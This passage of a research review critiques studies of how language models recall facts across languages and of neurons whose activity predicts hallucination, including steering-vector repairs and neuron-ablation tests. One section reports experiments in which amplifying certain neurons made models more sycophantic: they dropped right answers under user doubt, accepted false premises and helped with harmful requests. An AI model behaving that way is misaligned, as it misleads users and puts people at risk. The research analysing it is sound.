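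The model answered 21.3% of the 2,385 non-English prompts correctly. Lu and colleagues sorted the 1,877 errors by whether the logit lens, applied at the last token, ranked the correct English answer first in layer 21. It did in 407 errors (21.7%), which they attribute to faulty conversion. They attribute the other 1,470 (78.3%) to weak use of the English recall mechanism. Both percentages pool the five non-English languages.

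Layer 21 was chosen because the English answer ranked first there, on average, when the model went on to answer correctly. The conversion share would be 12% one layer earlier and about 23–25% in the next four layers, so the choice matters little within that range. But it rises to 51% at layer 26 and is 43% at layer 27. If the numbering starts at zero, layer 27 is the last, and its top word should be close to what the model outputs. The model may therefore often have answered in English, which is a failure to use the right language, not to recall the fact.

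The matching rule may also be too loose, since it accepts any token that appears inside the right answer. In a Spanish run, the fragment "mam" would count as the English "mammal" even if it was the start of "mamífero". This could partly explain why the English answer seemed to be present for 54% of French test questions and 46% of Spanish ones, but only 12–19% of questions in the three Asian languages.

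In 123 of the 508 correct runs, the English answer was not on top at layer 21, so these runs don't fit the route either. The Chinese test questions are an extreme case. The model got all 45 questions with the English answer on top wrong, and got six of the others right. In the correct runs where the English answer was not on top, the logit lens may have failed to detect it, or the model may not have needed it.

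### Evidence for the two faults

Lu and colleagues tested whether the model could translate the answers, using prompts such as "Please translate this word into Spanish. Word: mammal, Translation:". It got 56.1% right, compared with 21.3% on recall. They conclude that the model can translate but doesn't fully use this ability when recalling a fact.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the translation prompt supplies the English answer and the recall prompt does not. It is fairer to compare the 56.1% with the model's accuracy on recall questions where layer 21 already held the English answer, which was 48.6% (385 of 792). That reduces the difference from 35 points to about 8. The words in those questions were probably easier than average, so there may still be a fault in conversion.

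The model also used its late layers somewhat differently for the two tasks. The average cosine similarity between the two tasks' MLP activations in layers 22 to 27 was 0.5, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 that they are perpendicular. It's hard to know whether 0.5 is low without a figure for two unrelated tasks or for two sets of recall questions.

To explain the recall failure, the researchers looked for the word that expresses the relation, such as "religion". At layer 16, this word ranked first at the last token in 43.30% of English prompts and 32.65% of prompts in other languages. They infer that prompts in other languages don't engage the English mechanism strongly enough. But they searched only for the English word, so a model that represented the relation in Japanese would be counted as failing. Ranking the relation word first also seems unnecessary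 for a right answer, since the model answered about 61% of the English test prompts correctly.

Lu and colleagues' ablation experiment is more persuasive. For each relation, they found the five attention heads that mattered most for correct English answers, then removed them on prompts in other languages. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions the model had answered correctly. On errors without the English answer, removing the heads barely changed the score of either the right answer or the answer the model gave. The languages therefore seem to share some recall components, and these contribute little when recall fails. The experiment doesn't show why. The components would also contribute little if the model had never stored the fact, or if it had not identified the prompt as a request for a fact.

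If the English test result holds for all 477 facts, the model missed about 185 of them in English too. If the model lacks those facts, that could explain as many as 920 of the 1,877 errors in the other languages, without any fault specific to those languages. Lu and colleagues don't separate errors on facts that the model recalls in English from the rest.

### Prompts that don't ask the question

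Some of the published example prompts would be hard for anyone to complete. The English prompt "Elephant is biologically classified as a" stops where the answer belongs. Japanese and Korean put the verb last, and the prompts in those languages are complete sentences meaning "Elephants are biologically classified," with no place at the end for the word "mammal". The Korean prompt meant to be about the *Iliad* is instead about the language in which "Greek" was originally written, and the French and Spanish prompts about Brazil's currency each use the other language's name for the country. If the experiment used these prompts as printed, part of the gap between English and the other languages comes from the wording of the prompts.

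*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models retrieved more facts when prompted with whole sentences translated by Google Translate than with fixed templates into which names had been inserted. In Chinese, much of the gain came from keeping a name's Latin spelling, either alone or beside the Chinese version. Some apparent recall failures may therefore be failures to recognise a transliterated name.

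### Two vectors as repairs

Lu and colleagues designed one steering vector for each fault. The translation vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between two average activations at the last token:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{p \in T} h_p^{(\ell)} - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p \in C} h_p^{(\ell)}$$

Here $T$ is the set of translation prompts, $C$ the set of recall prompts, and $h_p^{(\ell)}$ the residual stream for prompt $p$. Both averages run over all languages and relations, so the vector can't contain the answer to a particular question. Adding $\Delta^{(21)}$ during recall should make the late layers behave as they do when the model translates.

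To make the recall vector, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token of prompts that begin with five solved examples in a question-and-answer format. They doubled this average and injected it at layer 3 of a run without examples. They subtracted nothing, so the vector includes whatever the example prompts have in common, including features they share with ordinary recall prompts.

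They built the vectors from 962 prompts, chose layers and strengths using another 287, and tested the repair on 1,495. This repair used settings fixed in advance, whereas the back-patching search could pick a different pair of layers for each question. The table gives accuracy on the test questions.

| Language of the prompt | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
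| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| All except English | 20.1% | 31.5% | 39.4% | 41.2% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

The paper's headline gains from using both vectors are 19.04 points on average and up to 37.6 points in one language. The gains calculated from its table are slightly larger, at 21.2 points on average and 39.4 for Chinese. The headline figures may come from the three random data splits used to compare the vectors with other methods.

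The vectors beat a procedure in which the model translates the question into English, answers it and translates the answer back. This procedure often failed at the first step, for example by mistaking Victor Hugo's novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* for the cathedral and answering "Latin". Fine-tuning and putting five solved examples in the prompt both did better overall than the vectors.

The main test used new facts from the same ten relations. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues kept whole relations out of the data used to build the vectors, and the vectors still beat the translation procedure and roughly matched fine-tuning. They don't name the held-out relations, so readers can't judge how much these differed from the rest. The vectors also raised accuracy in most languages on another dataset, KLAR, and in a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B. Accuracy fell in a few cases, such as Catalan in Llama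 and Dutch in Qwen.

### Whether each vector fixed its own kind of error

If the diagnosis is right, the translation vector should mainly improve conversion, and the recall vector should mainly help the model reach the English answer.

| | Right English answer at layer 21 | Right final answer, given the right English answer |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 29.3% | 39.6% |
| Translation vector | 33.5% | 67.7% |
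| Recall vector | 51.6% | 61.1% |
| Both | 54.9% | 61.3% |

The translation vector's effects fit the prediction quite well. It raised the conversion rate from 39.56% to 67.74% and had only a small effect on the first stage. These rates are averages over five languages, and nearly half of the rise comes from Chinese, which went from 0 to 67%. Without Chinese, the average rose from 49% to 68%.

The recall vector was much less specific. It raised the conversion rate by 21.5 points, about three quarters as much as the vector designed for that purpose. It also raised English accuracy by 11 points, although weak use of an English mechanism should not be a problem for English prompts. Adding the translation vector to the recall vector raised accuracy by less than 2 points, so the two vectors seem to fix many of the same errors.

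Even the conversion rates can be misleading, because a vector can change which questions have the right English answer at layer 21. In French, the model had the English answer on 134 questions without the translation vector and converted 97 of them, or 72%. With the vector, it had the English answer on 119 and converted 96, or 81%. The rate rose by 8 points although the number of successful conversions fell by one. Lu and colleagues could avoid this problem by applying each vector separately to the errors they had already sorted and counting how many of each kind it corrected.

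The results also include only net accuracy, not how many right answers each vector made wrong. In English, the translation vector reduced the number of right answers from 152 to 146, so it must have made at least six wrong. In the other languages, gains could hide many more of these losses.

### What else the vectors might do

Lu and colleagues report no control with random vectors of the same length or with a vector taken from an unrelated task. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used a similar vector, the average difference between activations on parallel examples in two languages, to help models answer questions in another language after seeing solved examples in English. This improved results across three datasets, 19 languages and three models. Such vectors can therefore be useful, but without a control it is unclear how much of the gain in recall that Lu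 and colleagues found depended on the vectors' direction.

A control should also rule out an effect of format. The recall prompts are unfinished sentences, whereas the prompts used to derive both vectors end with a label, "A:" or "Translation:", that calls for a short answer. The vectors may only make the model more likely to give a short answer. A Chinese sentence that ends in the word for "is" can naturally continue with the word for "what", which turns it into a question. Lu and colleagues noticed that the top word in their readings was often nonsense such as "WHAT" before they applied the translation vector and a sensible answer such as "mammals" afterwards. This would fit an initial failure to identify the task. Such a failure would also explain why the recall vector helped in English, why it improved both stages, and why five solved examples worked so well.

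To test this, researchers could build a vector from prompts with the same layout but an unrelated task, such as "Word: hot, Opposite:", and tune its layer and strength as carefully as those of the original vectors. If it repaired nearly as many errors, the original vectors' repairs would be poor evidence about translation or English recall.

### Whether recall passes through English

Much of the evidence for the English route comes from the logit lens, which may be biased towards English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same activations, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The plain logit lens often pointed to English. A tuned lens, which first adjusts each layer's activations to the format of the last layer, favored the languages in the prompt, as did a probe that compared each activation with typical activations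 for text in each language. The disagreement was especially clear in Llama-3.1, a close relative of the model that Lu and colleagues studied. Bayazit and colleagues ran no interventions and can't say which method is right. The tuned lens could be biased too, since it may just anticipate the language of the final output.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, intervened on the model and used the kind of control that the vector experiments lacked. They took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's vector from the good run into the bad one. For comparison, they copied in the vector from a different sentence, or an average over many sentences. When the good runs were translations into English, all three kinds of vector switched the output to English at layers 15 and 16, so the switch did not depend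 on the sentence. From layer 17, only the vector from the matching sentence improved the content.

The same onset of content appeared on a multiple-choice reading test. Accuracy was 10% without a patch, 22% with the matching vector copied in at layer 16, and 71% at layer 17. With vectors from other questions, accuracy levelled off near the 25% expected by chance. The model settled on a specific non-English language only around layer 24. In two other models, content also appeared before the language was settled.

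This supports part of the English account, since a default towards English appears early and the target language appears late. It does not show that the answer is recalled in English and then translated, because the English signal appeared before the content and worked without it. Both tasks also supplied the relevant text, so the experiments did not test recall from the weights.

Other studies also find that models often fail at the last stage, but they do not share the view that the middle stage is in English. According to *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), models hold facts in a language-independent form through most layers and make errors in the final transition to a particular language. A linear shortcut around the last layers improved accuracy. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) also attributes a large share of failures to the late conversion into the target language, based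 on word translation from three source languages into 36 target languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) allows that recall can fail at the first or last stage, when a model does not connect a name with its counterpart in another language.

How strongly a model's middle layers favor English probably depends on its training. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) suggests that training on a more balanced mix of languages reduces the dominance of English, and notes that a version of Llama-2 adapted to Japanese defaults to Japanese instead. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that activations for five languages converged to different degrees in the middle layers of a Llama 3 model. It assumed that this shared space was English, so the convergence is not independent evidence that the model routes other languages through English.

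A shared representation space may not be enough for a model to recall a fact in every language. *PolyFact* (2026) reports that training on parallel texts brought the internal representations of different languages closer together, yet models still struggled to produce the facts outside English. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed a model through training and found that transfer between languages was mostly limited to relations involving named entities. How often a fact appeared in a given language mattered more. Some errors may therefore occur because the model seldom saw the fact in that language, and steering the late layers would not obviously fix them.

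Lu and colleagues did not use their diagnosis to predict errors on unseen questions. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) tried to predict which facts a model would miss in each language from how closely each fact's English representation aligned with the directions typical of that language. In Llama-2-7B, its ranking of facts beat chance (0.5) in every language but Japanese (0.497), out of ten tested. In Qwen2.5-14B, the exception was Chinese (0.474). The method can therefore help predict which facts a model will miss, but it fails in two of the languages where the vectors helped most.

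Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, doubt that a broken step is the main problem. They argue that a model's answers in the target language often vary around the right one rather than being consistently wrong. Combining several responses raised scores for transfer between languages by up to 12 points. Asking each failed question many times could distinguish the two accounts. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer in Japanese, a fault in conversion or recall remains a good candidate. If its answers vary and "仏教" is the most common, the model can already reach the fact without either vector.

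## Neurons whose activity predicts hallucination

Researchers can also look for the cause of recall failures without first proposing a faulty step. They record how active each neuron is when a model answers correctly and when it answers wrongly, then use a classifier to find the neurons whose activity differs. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to distinguish many wrong answers from right ones. The paper calls these neurons H-neurons, after "hallucination" (fluent but false output), and claims that they also causally affect behavior. Several groups have since tested whether the neurons detect errors and whether changing them changes the answers.

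### Choosing a few neurons out of hundreds of thousands

Each neuron in an MLP adds its own vector to the layer's output. Gao and colleagues scored neuron $j$ at token $t$ by the length of that vector relative to the whole output, a measure called CETT:

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\,\lVert w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

Here $z_{j,t}$ is the neuron's activity, $w_j$ is the vector it writes when its activity is 1, and $h_t$ is the output of the whole MLP. A score of 0.02 means that the vector the neuron adds is 2% as long as the MLP's output. Gao and colleagues call this a measure of causal efficacy, but it ignores the vector's direction and whether later layers use it. A neuron that pushes towards "Canberra" gets the same score as one that pushes towards "Sydney" if the vectors they add are the same length.

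To collect examples, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of many questions from TriviaQA, a set of general trivia. They kept 1,000 questions that a model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times. GPT-4o then marked the words that stated the answer, and the researchers averaged each neuron's score over those words. They trained a logistic regression to recognise the answer words of wrong responses and to reject everything else, including the filler words around the answers. Training minimised

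$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty, known as L1, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which are more active in wrong answers, are the H-neurons. By the published proportions, there were about 160 in Mistral-7B and only about nine in Llama-3.1-8B, out of roughly 459,000 in each model.

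For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table lists accuracy for the selected neurons first, then for the random ones.

| Model | TriviaQA | Google searches | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% / 61.7% | 71.5% / 56.1% | 75.5% / 59.4% | 91.1% / 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 81.0% / 61.1% | 71.3% / 56.8% | 69.5% / 52.8% | 86.6% / 57.4% |
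| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% / 62.0% | 70.7% / 59.7% | 71.0% / 56.0% | 71.9% / 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% / 65.2% | 68.6% / 58.5% | 72.0% / 61.8% | 95.9% / 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% / 56.1% | 63.3% / 53.0% | 66.0% / 52.9% | 43.1% / 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% / 68.4% | 67.2% / 58.9% | 74.3% / 66.9% | 96.7% / 69.6% |

On the first three question sets, half of the tested answers were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier was 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate with the selected neurons than with random ones, although the researchers had trained it only on TriviaQA. Results are less consistent in the last column, which covers questions about invented entities, such as who makes a medicine that does not exist. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the selected neurons was below 50% and lower than with random ones. Because these questions have no right answer, the classifier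 may only have had to distinguish made-up answers from refusals, which could explain why random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

The classifier takes its input from the answer words, so it can detect errors in an answer the model has already written but can't predict them from the question. The comparison with random neurons controls only for the number of neurons, so the selected neurons may partly be detecting obscure subjects.

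Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers to the base versions of the six models, which had not yet been trained for chat. The classifiers still performed better than chance, and chat training had changed the H-neurons' weights relatively little. The signal therefore seems to form during the initial training on text prediction, but it could form then whether or not it causes the errors.

### Scaling the neurons changed compliance

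To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activity by a factor between 0 and 3, where 1 leaves it unchanged. They then measured four behaviors:

- answering questions with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
- accepting fabricated information in the prompt
- abandoning a right answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- helping with harmful requests

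Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests, though not smoothly in every model. Gao and colleagues concluded that H-neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On their account, a model invents an answer because the user seems to expect one.

None of the four tests shows whether the model answered ordinary factual questions more accurately. The third includes some TriviaQA questions, but it measures only how often the model gives up an answer that was right at first, so it would miss a change in recall. Gao and colleagues did measure TriviaQA accuracy with the neurons suppressed, but they don't report it. They used it to choose the penalty $\lambda$, maximizing the sum of that accuracy and the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples.

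They also don't describe scaling randomly chosen neurons for comparison, so part of the change in compliance could come from disturbing the model. They acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the predictive neurons is not enough for effective control.

Even if the over-compliance account is right, it explains only why a model answers when it should decline, not why it lacked the right answer. The known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku have the same limit.

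### Why a sparse classifier can pick the wrong neuron

Suppose neurons A and B have identical activity in every answer, and the best prediction requires their weights to add up to 2. The classifier can split this total between them in many ways.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three versions make the same predictions. The L1 penalty depends on the sum of the weights, so it is the same for all three. If B is 5% more active than A in the training sample, a weight of about 1.90 on B has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A, so the L1 penalty is smallest when the classifier puts all the weight on B and drops A. In another sample, where A happens to be 5% more active, the classifier would keep A and drop B. With an L2 penalty, which depends on the squared weights, it would keep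 both in either sample.

Which neuron the classifier selects can affect the result of a causal test. If A pushes the model towards the wrong answer and B only responds to the same input, a classifier may select B, and setting B to zero would leave the error in place. If both neurons push towards the wrong answer, setting one to zero would remove only about half of their combined effect. A short list can therefore include neurons that don't contribute to the error, and a failed intervention on that list doesn't rule out a cause among the neurons that the classifier dropped.

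In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the neurons that classifiers selected to predict hallucination in Gemma 3 4B were correlated with neurons left out. They trained separate classifiers on TriviaQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and Google searches from NQ-Open. Together, the classifiers selected 22 neurons, 19 of which had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected.

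Cavus and colleagues also refitted the classifiers on resampled training data and compared the resulting lists of neurons by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average similarities for the three question sets were 0.47, 0.69 and 0.45. For two lists of ten neurons, 0.47 means they share about six. When they switched to the L2 penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, the new lists contained one of the ten original TriviaQA neurons, two of the eight BioASQ neurons and none of the four NQ-Open neurons.

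Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared in the lists for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and again in MedGemma, a medical version of the model. Two random lists of ten out of 348,160 neurons would almost never overlap, so the selection isn't completely arbitrary. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating neuron 4146 alone but didn't do so. Their results make it hard to claim that the error signal is located in the listed neurons, even though the activity of those neurons is good for detecting errors.

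Cavus and colleagues replicated the detection result itself. Their classifier, trained on TriviaQA, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 71.2% on TriviaQA, 78.1% on BioASQ and 65.3% on NQ-Open. Gao and colleagues had reported 76.9%, 71.0% and 70.7% for the same model, so the two classifiers seem about equally good. Cavus and colleagues write that their margins exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they measured how far an AUROC rose above 0.5, whereas the original margins were differences in accuracy from random neurons.

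### Random neurons can detect errors too

If many neurons carry the same information, a large enough random sample should include some of them. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Readable but Not Controllable*, using four sets of medical questions with three medical models and the general Llama-3.1-8B. They read the activations of one layer at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. Selected neurons predicted hallucination clearly better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the two performed equally well by about 300 neurons.

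Nine carefully chosen neurons should outperform nine random ones whether the signal is confined to the chosen nine or spread across thousands. The original comparison with random neurons therefore shows that the selection found an efficient detector, but not that the rest of the network lacks the information.

The medical results have their own weakness, because the researchers combined question sets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74.2% of the questions in one set wrong but only 4.7% in another. A classifier could score well just by recognising which set a question came from. The last column of the table shows the AUROC of a classifier that did only this, calculated from the published error counts.

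| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Knowing only the question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the neurons added little to what could be predicted from the question set alone. When the researchers trained and tested PMC-LLaMA's detector on one set of exam questions at a time, its AUROC was only 0.600 for one set and 0.586 for the other. Random neurons may therefore have done well because almost any few hundred neurons can distinguish a licensing exam question from a question about a research article. Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence, because its detector scored 0.859 and 0.785 within the same two exam sets and so must have detected more than the source of the question.

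The way researchers score neurons also affects which ones they find. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons once by raw activity and once by CETT. Detection was almost equally good either way, but the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons, depending on the model.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, found a similar pattern for general knowledge. They selected neurons using 4,000 pairs of right and wrong answers from CounterFact. Both answers in a pair concerned the same relation, such as a person's native language, to keep the selection from favoring neurons that merely respond to a difficult kind of question. They then used the selected neurons to train detectors on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA in three models. Large random sets of neurons were competitive with selected ones, and selection helped mainly when the set was very small.

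### Factual recall and other kinds of error

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tests whether neurons whose activity predicts hallucination in one domain also predict it in others. In each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Vaddi and Vaddi trained a sparse classifier on each of six datasets, then tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the training domain and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that different domains have different populations of hallucination neurons.

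Vaddi and Vaddi's datasets differ in task as well as subject. Besides TriviaQA, they used tasks that require a model to match legal holdings to cases, judge the sentiment of financial sentences, answer school science questions, make moral judgments and find vulnerabilities in code. They label any wrong answer a hallucination, but a model that classifies a gloomy sentence about a company's profits as neutral has misjudged its tone, not failed to recall a fact. The drop to 0.563 therefore doesn't show that failures to recall legal facts and failures to recall financial facts involve different neurons.

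Classifiers transfer better when all the datasets ask for facts. The classifier that Cavus and colleagues trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on Google searches. Transfer can still depend on direction, since their biomedical classifier scored only 0.626 on TriviaQA.

Answer format might explain some of the other results. Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both involve structured reasoning, but both are also multiple-choice tasks. In the model Nemotron-4B, a classifier trained on code scored just 0.210 on moral judgments, far below chance. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as evidence of opposed mechanisms, but both tasks have two possible answers. If the model's wrong answers are mostly "yes" on code and "no" on moral judgments, a classifier that detects "yes"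 would flag errors in the first task and right answers in the second. Vaddi and Vaddi could test this by comparing only cases in which the model gave the same answer.

### Suppressing the neurons and checking the answers

If H-neurons cause wrong answers, suppressing them should correct some of those answers, or at least turn them into refusals. Amplifying them should produce more errors, and doing the same to random neurons from the same layers should have neither effect. Cavus and colleagues ran the factual test whose results the original study did not report. They used 500 questions and five random seeds, and either set the neurons' activity to zero or doubled it.

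| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-neurons at zero | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppressing the H-neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but it should have raised accuracy if these neurons caused errors. Suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, so only 1.0 point of the drop, or five questions in 500, was specific to the H-neurons. In MedGemma, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8, so the drop specific to the H-neurons was 2.7 points.

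Cavus and colleagues nevertheless take the results as confirmation that H-neurons have causal control, because suppressing them changed accuracy significantly. They used McNemar's test, which compares how many questions changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. They applied it to the suppressed model and the unchanged model, but didn't test the suppressed model against the random condition. They also give no margin of error for the random figures, so it's unclear whether the 1.0-point difference is more than noise. At most, the result suggests that these neurons help the model answer correctly.

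Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, by 0.6 points in Gemma and 1.9 in MedGemma. A drop is expected if the neurons cause errors, but since reducing their activity lowered accuracy too, the simplest explanation is that any departure from normal activity does some harm. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the interventions damaged other abilities.

Their scoring also makes the over-compliance account hard to test, because they count refusals as wrong answers. In a hypothetical set of 500 questions, if suppression turned 30 wrong answers into refusals, the model would be more honest but its accuracy wouldn't change. If suppression also turned 12 right answers into refusals, accuracy would fall by 2.4 points, as it did in Gemma. Counting right, wrong and declined answers separately would show whether anything like this happened.

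Vaddi and Vaddi found that scaling the neurons' activity had almost no effect on errors. They tested three models on 200 held-out questions from each of six datasets. Setting the neurons to zero raised the error rate by an average of 0.19 percentage points, or about seven questions in 3,600, and tripling their activity lowered it by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant, and scaling random neurons had an average effect close to zero. Most of the datasets don't test factual recall, but the experiment is a fair test of the idea that these neurons control errors in general.

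Vankadaru and colleagues steered their medical models in three ways: through the neurons with the highest scores, along the main direction of variation in the activations, and along the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons (95% interval for the difference: −0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger steering did not reliably change correctness, and none of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant advantage over the controls. Some of these comparisons included fewer than 50 errors, so they could have missed a modest effect. The interventions also changed only one layer.

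One possible explanation for these failures is that the wider group of correlated neurons causes errors, but researchers changed so few of its members that the rest compensated. To test this, researchers could suppress each selected neuron together with its close correlates, then compare the effect with that of suppressing equally large and equally correlated groups elsewhere in the same layers.

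Alternatively, the neurons may respond to a failure that has already happened. If a model never stored the name of a village's mayor, some neurons may be more active because nothing was retrieved, and suppressing them can't supply the name. The neurons would then be useful for detecting hallucination but not for controlling it, even if the researchers had identified every neuron that carries the signal. As with the refusals that Kazei suppressed, a fairer test would use facts that the model has been shown to store.

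### Fabricated citations

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a study of academic references, makes the strongest claim of control over errors. It cites the H-neuron study as showing that suppression reduces errors on factual questions, a result that Gao and colleagues don't report. Chen, Quan and colleagues then tried something similar. They asked nine models to list references from memory on 50 topics in computer science and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). Author lists were wrong most often. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got only 13.1% of them right when it had to give 15 references at a time.

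The researchers looked for neurons in that model separately for each field. They used an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and tends to keep correlated neurons together. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs and were more active in wrong fields. Out of 1.77 million neurons, this left between 30 for DOIs and 224 for titles. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed. This procedure addresses the instability that Cavus and colleagues found, but it can't show which neurons cause errors, because a neuron that always accompanies an error without causing it would also pass.

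Chen and colleagues then scaled the neurons and had the model write new references. The table shows how often the model got each field right when they scaled the neurons selected for that field.

| Field | Unchanged | Set to zero | Doubled | Quadrupled | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 73.2% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
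| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

The paper concludes that suppression improves accuracy across reference fields. The table shows gains of just over 6 points for titles and authors, almost no change for DOIs, and losses of 2.0 points for years and 6.1 for venues. The average gain is about 1 point. Each condition covered about 100 references, so a gain of 6 points is about six references and could easily be due to chance.

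Suppressing the selected neurons scores 22.9 points better on titles than suppressing random ones, but 16.4 of those points come from the random intervention making the model worse. That much damage is surprising, because so few of the 1.77 million neurons were zeroed and random interventions had little effect in the other studies. Until someone explains the drop, the comparison with the unchanged model is safer. Chen and colleagues report $p = 0.062$ for the comparison with random neurons. They excluded venue as a tie, which left four fields. All four differences were positive, and 0.062 is the lowest value their test can give with four fields.

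Amplification gives more consistent results. Accuracy fell in all five fields when Chen and colleagues doubled the activity of the neurons they had selected, and fell further when they quadrupled it, as expected if these neurons cause errors. However, they ran the random control only for suppression, so they can't rule out that amplifying any neurons this much would do similar harm. Quadrupling the activity of the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like a general breakdown than a fault in recalling titles.

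The DOI neurons had a more specific effect. Quadrupling their activity lowered DOI accuracy by 16.5 points while accuracy on the other four fields rose. If this result replicates in a larger sample with a random control, it would be good evidence that those neurons can cause DOI errors. It still wouldn't show that they cause the errors the model makes on its own, especially since setting them to zero fixed almost none of those errors.

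Suppressing the neurons had less specific effects. Setting the title neurons to zero raised year accuracy by 6.0 points, while setting the year neurons to zero lowered it by 2.0 points.

All of these changes are hard to interpret because the model chooses which papers to cite. An intervention that led it to cite better-known papers could raise accuracy on several fields without helping it recall anything about the papers it had originally cited. Chen and colleagues could avoid this by giving the model a real title and asking only for the authors. They could then scale the author neurons and matched random neurons up and down, and count how many wrong author lists became right and how many right ones became wrong.

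## Forecasting errors from the question and the model's early processing

The classifier that picks out H-neurons needs the words of an answer the model has already written. Its forecast still counts as prospective if nobody has checked the answer, but a forecast made earlier, from the question or the model's processing of it, is more useful. Some researchers have made prediction their main evidence, while others began by naming a faulty component.

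### Attention to the words that constrain the answer

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) trereats a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. If a user asks for the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born, the constraint is his name, and only one year satisfies it. Some questions have two constraints, such as a request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939.

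When the model is about to write its answer, each attention head puts some weight on the words of the constraint. The researchers used these weights to estimate the probability of a right answer:

$$\hat{P}(\text{right}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{l,h} w_{l,h}\, A_{l,h}\Big)$$

Here $A_{l,h}$ is the largest weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ puts on any token of the constraint, $w_{l,h}$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The formula has one input per head, which makes 1,024 inputs for the smallest model tested.

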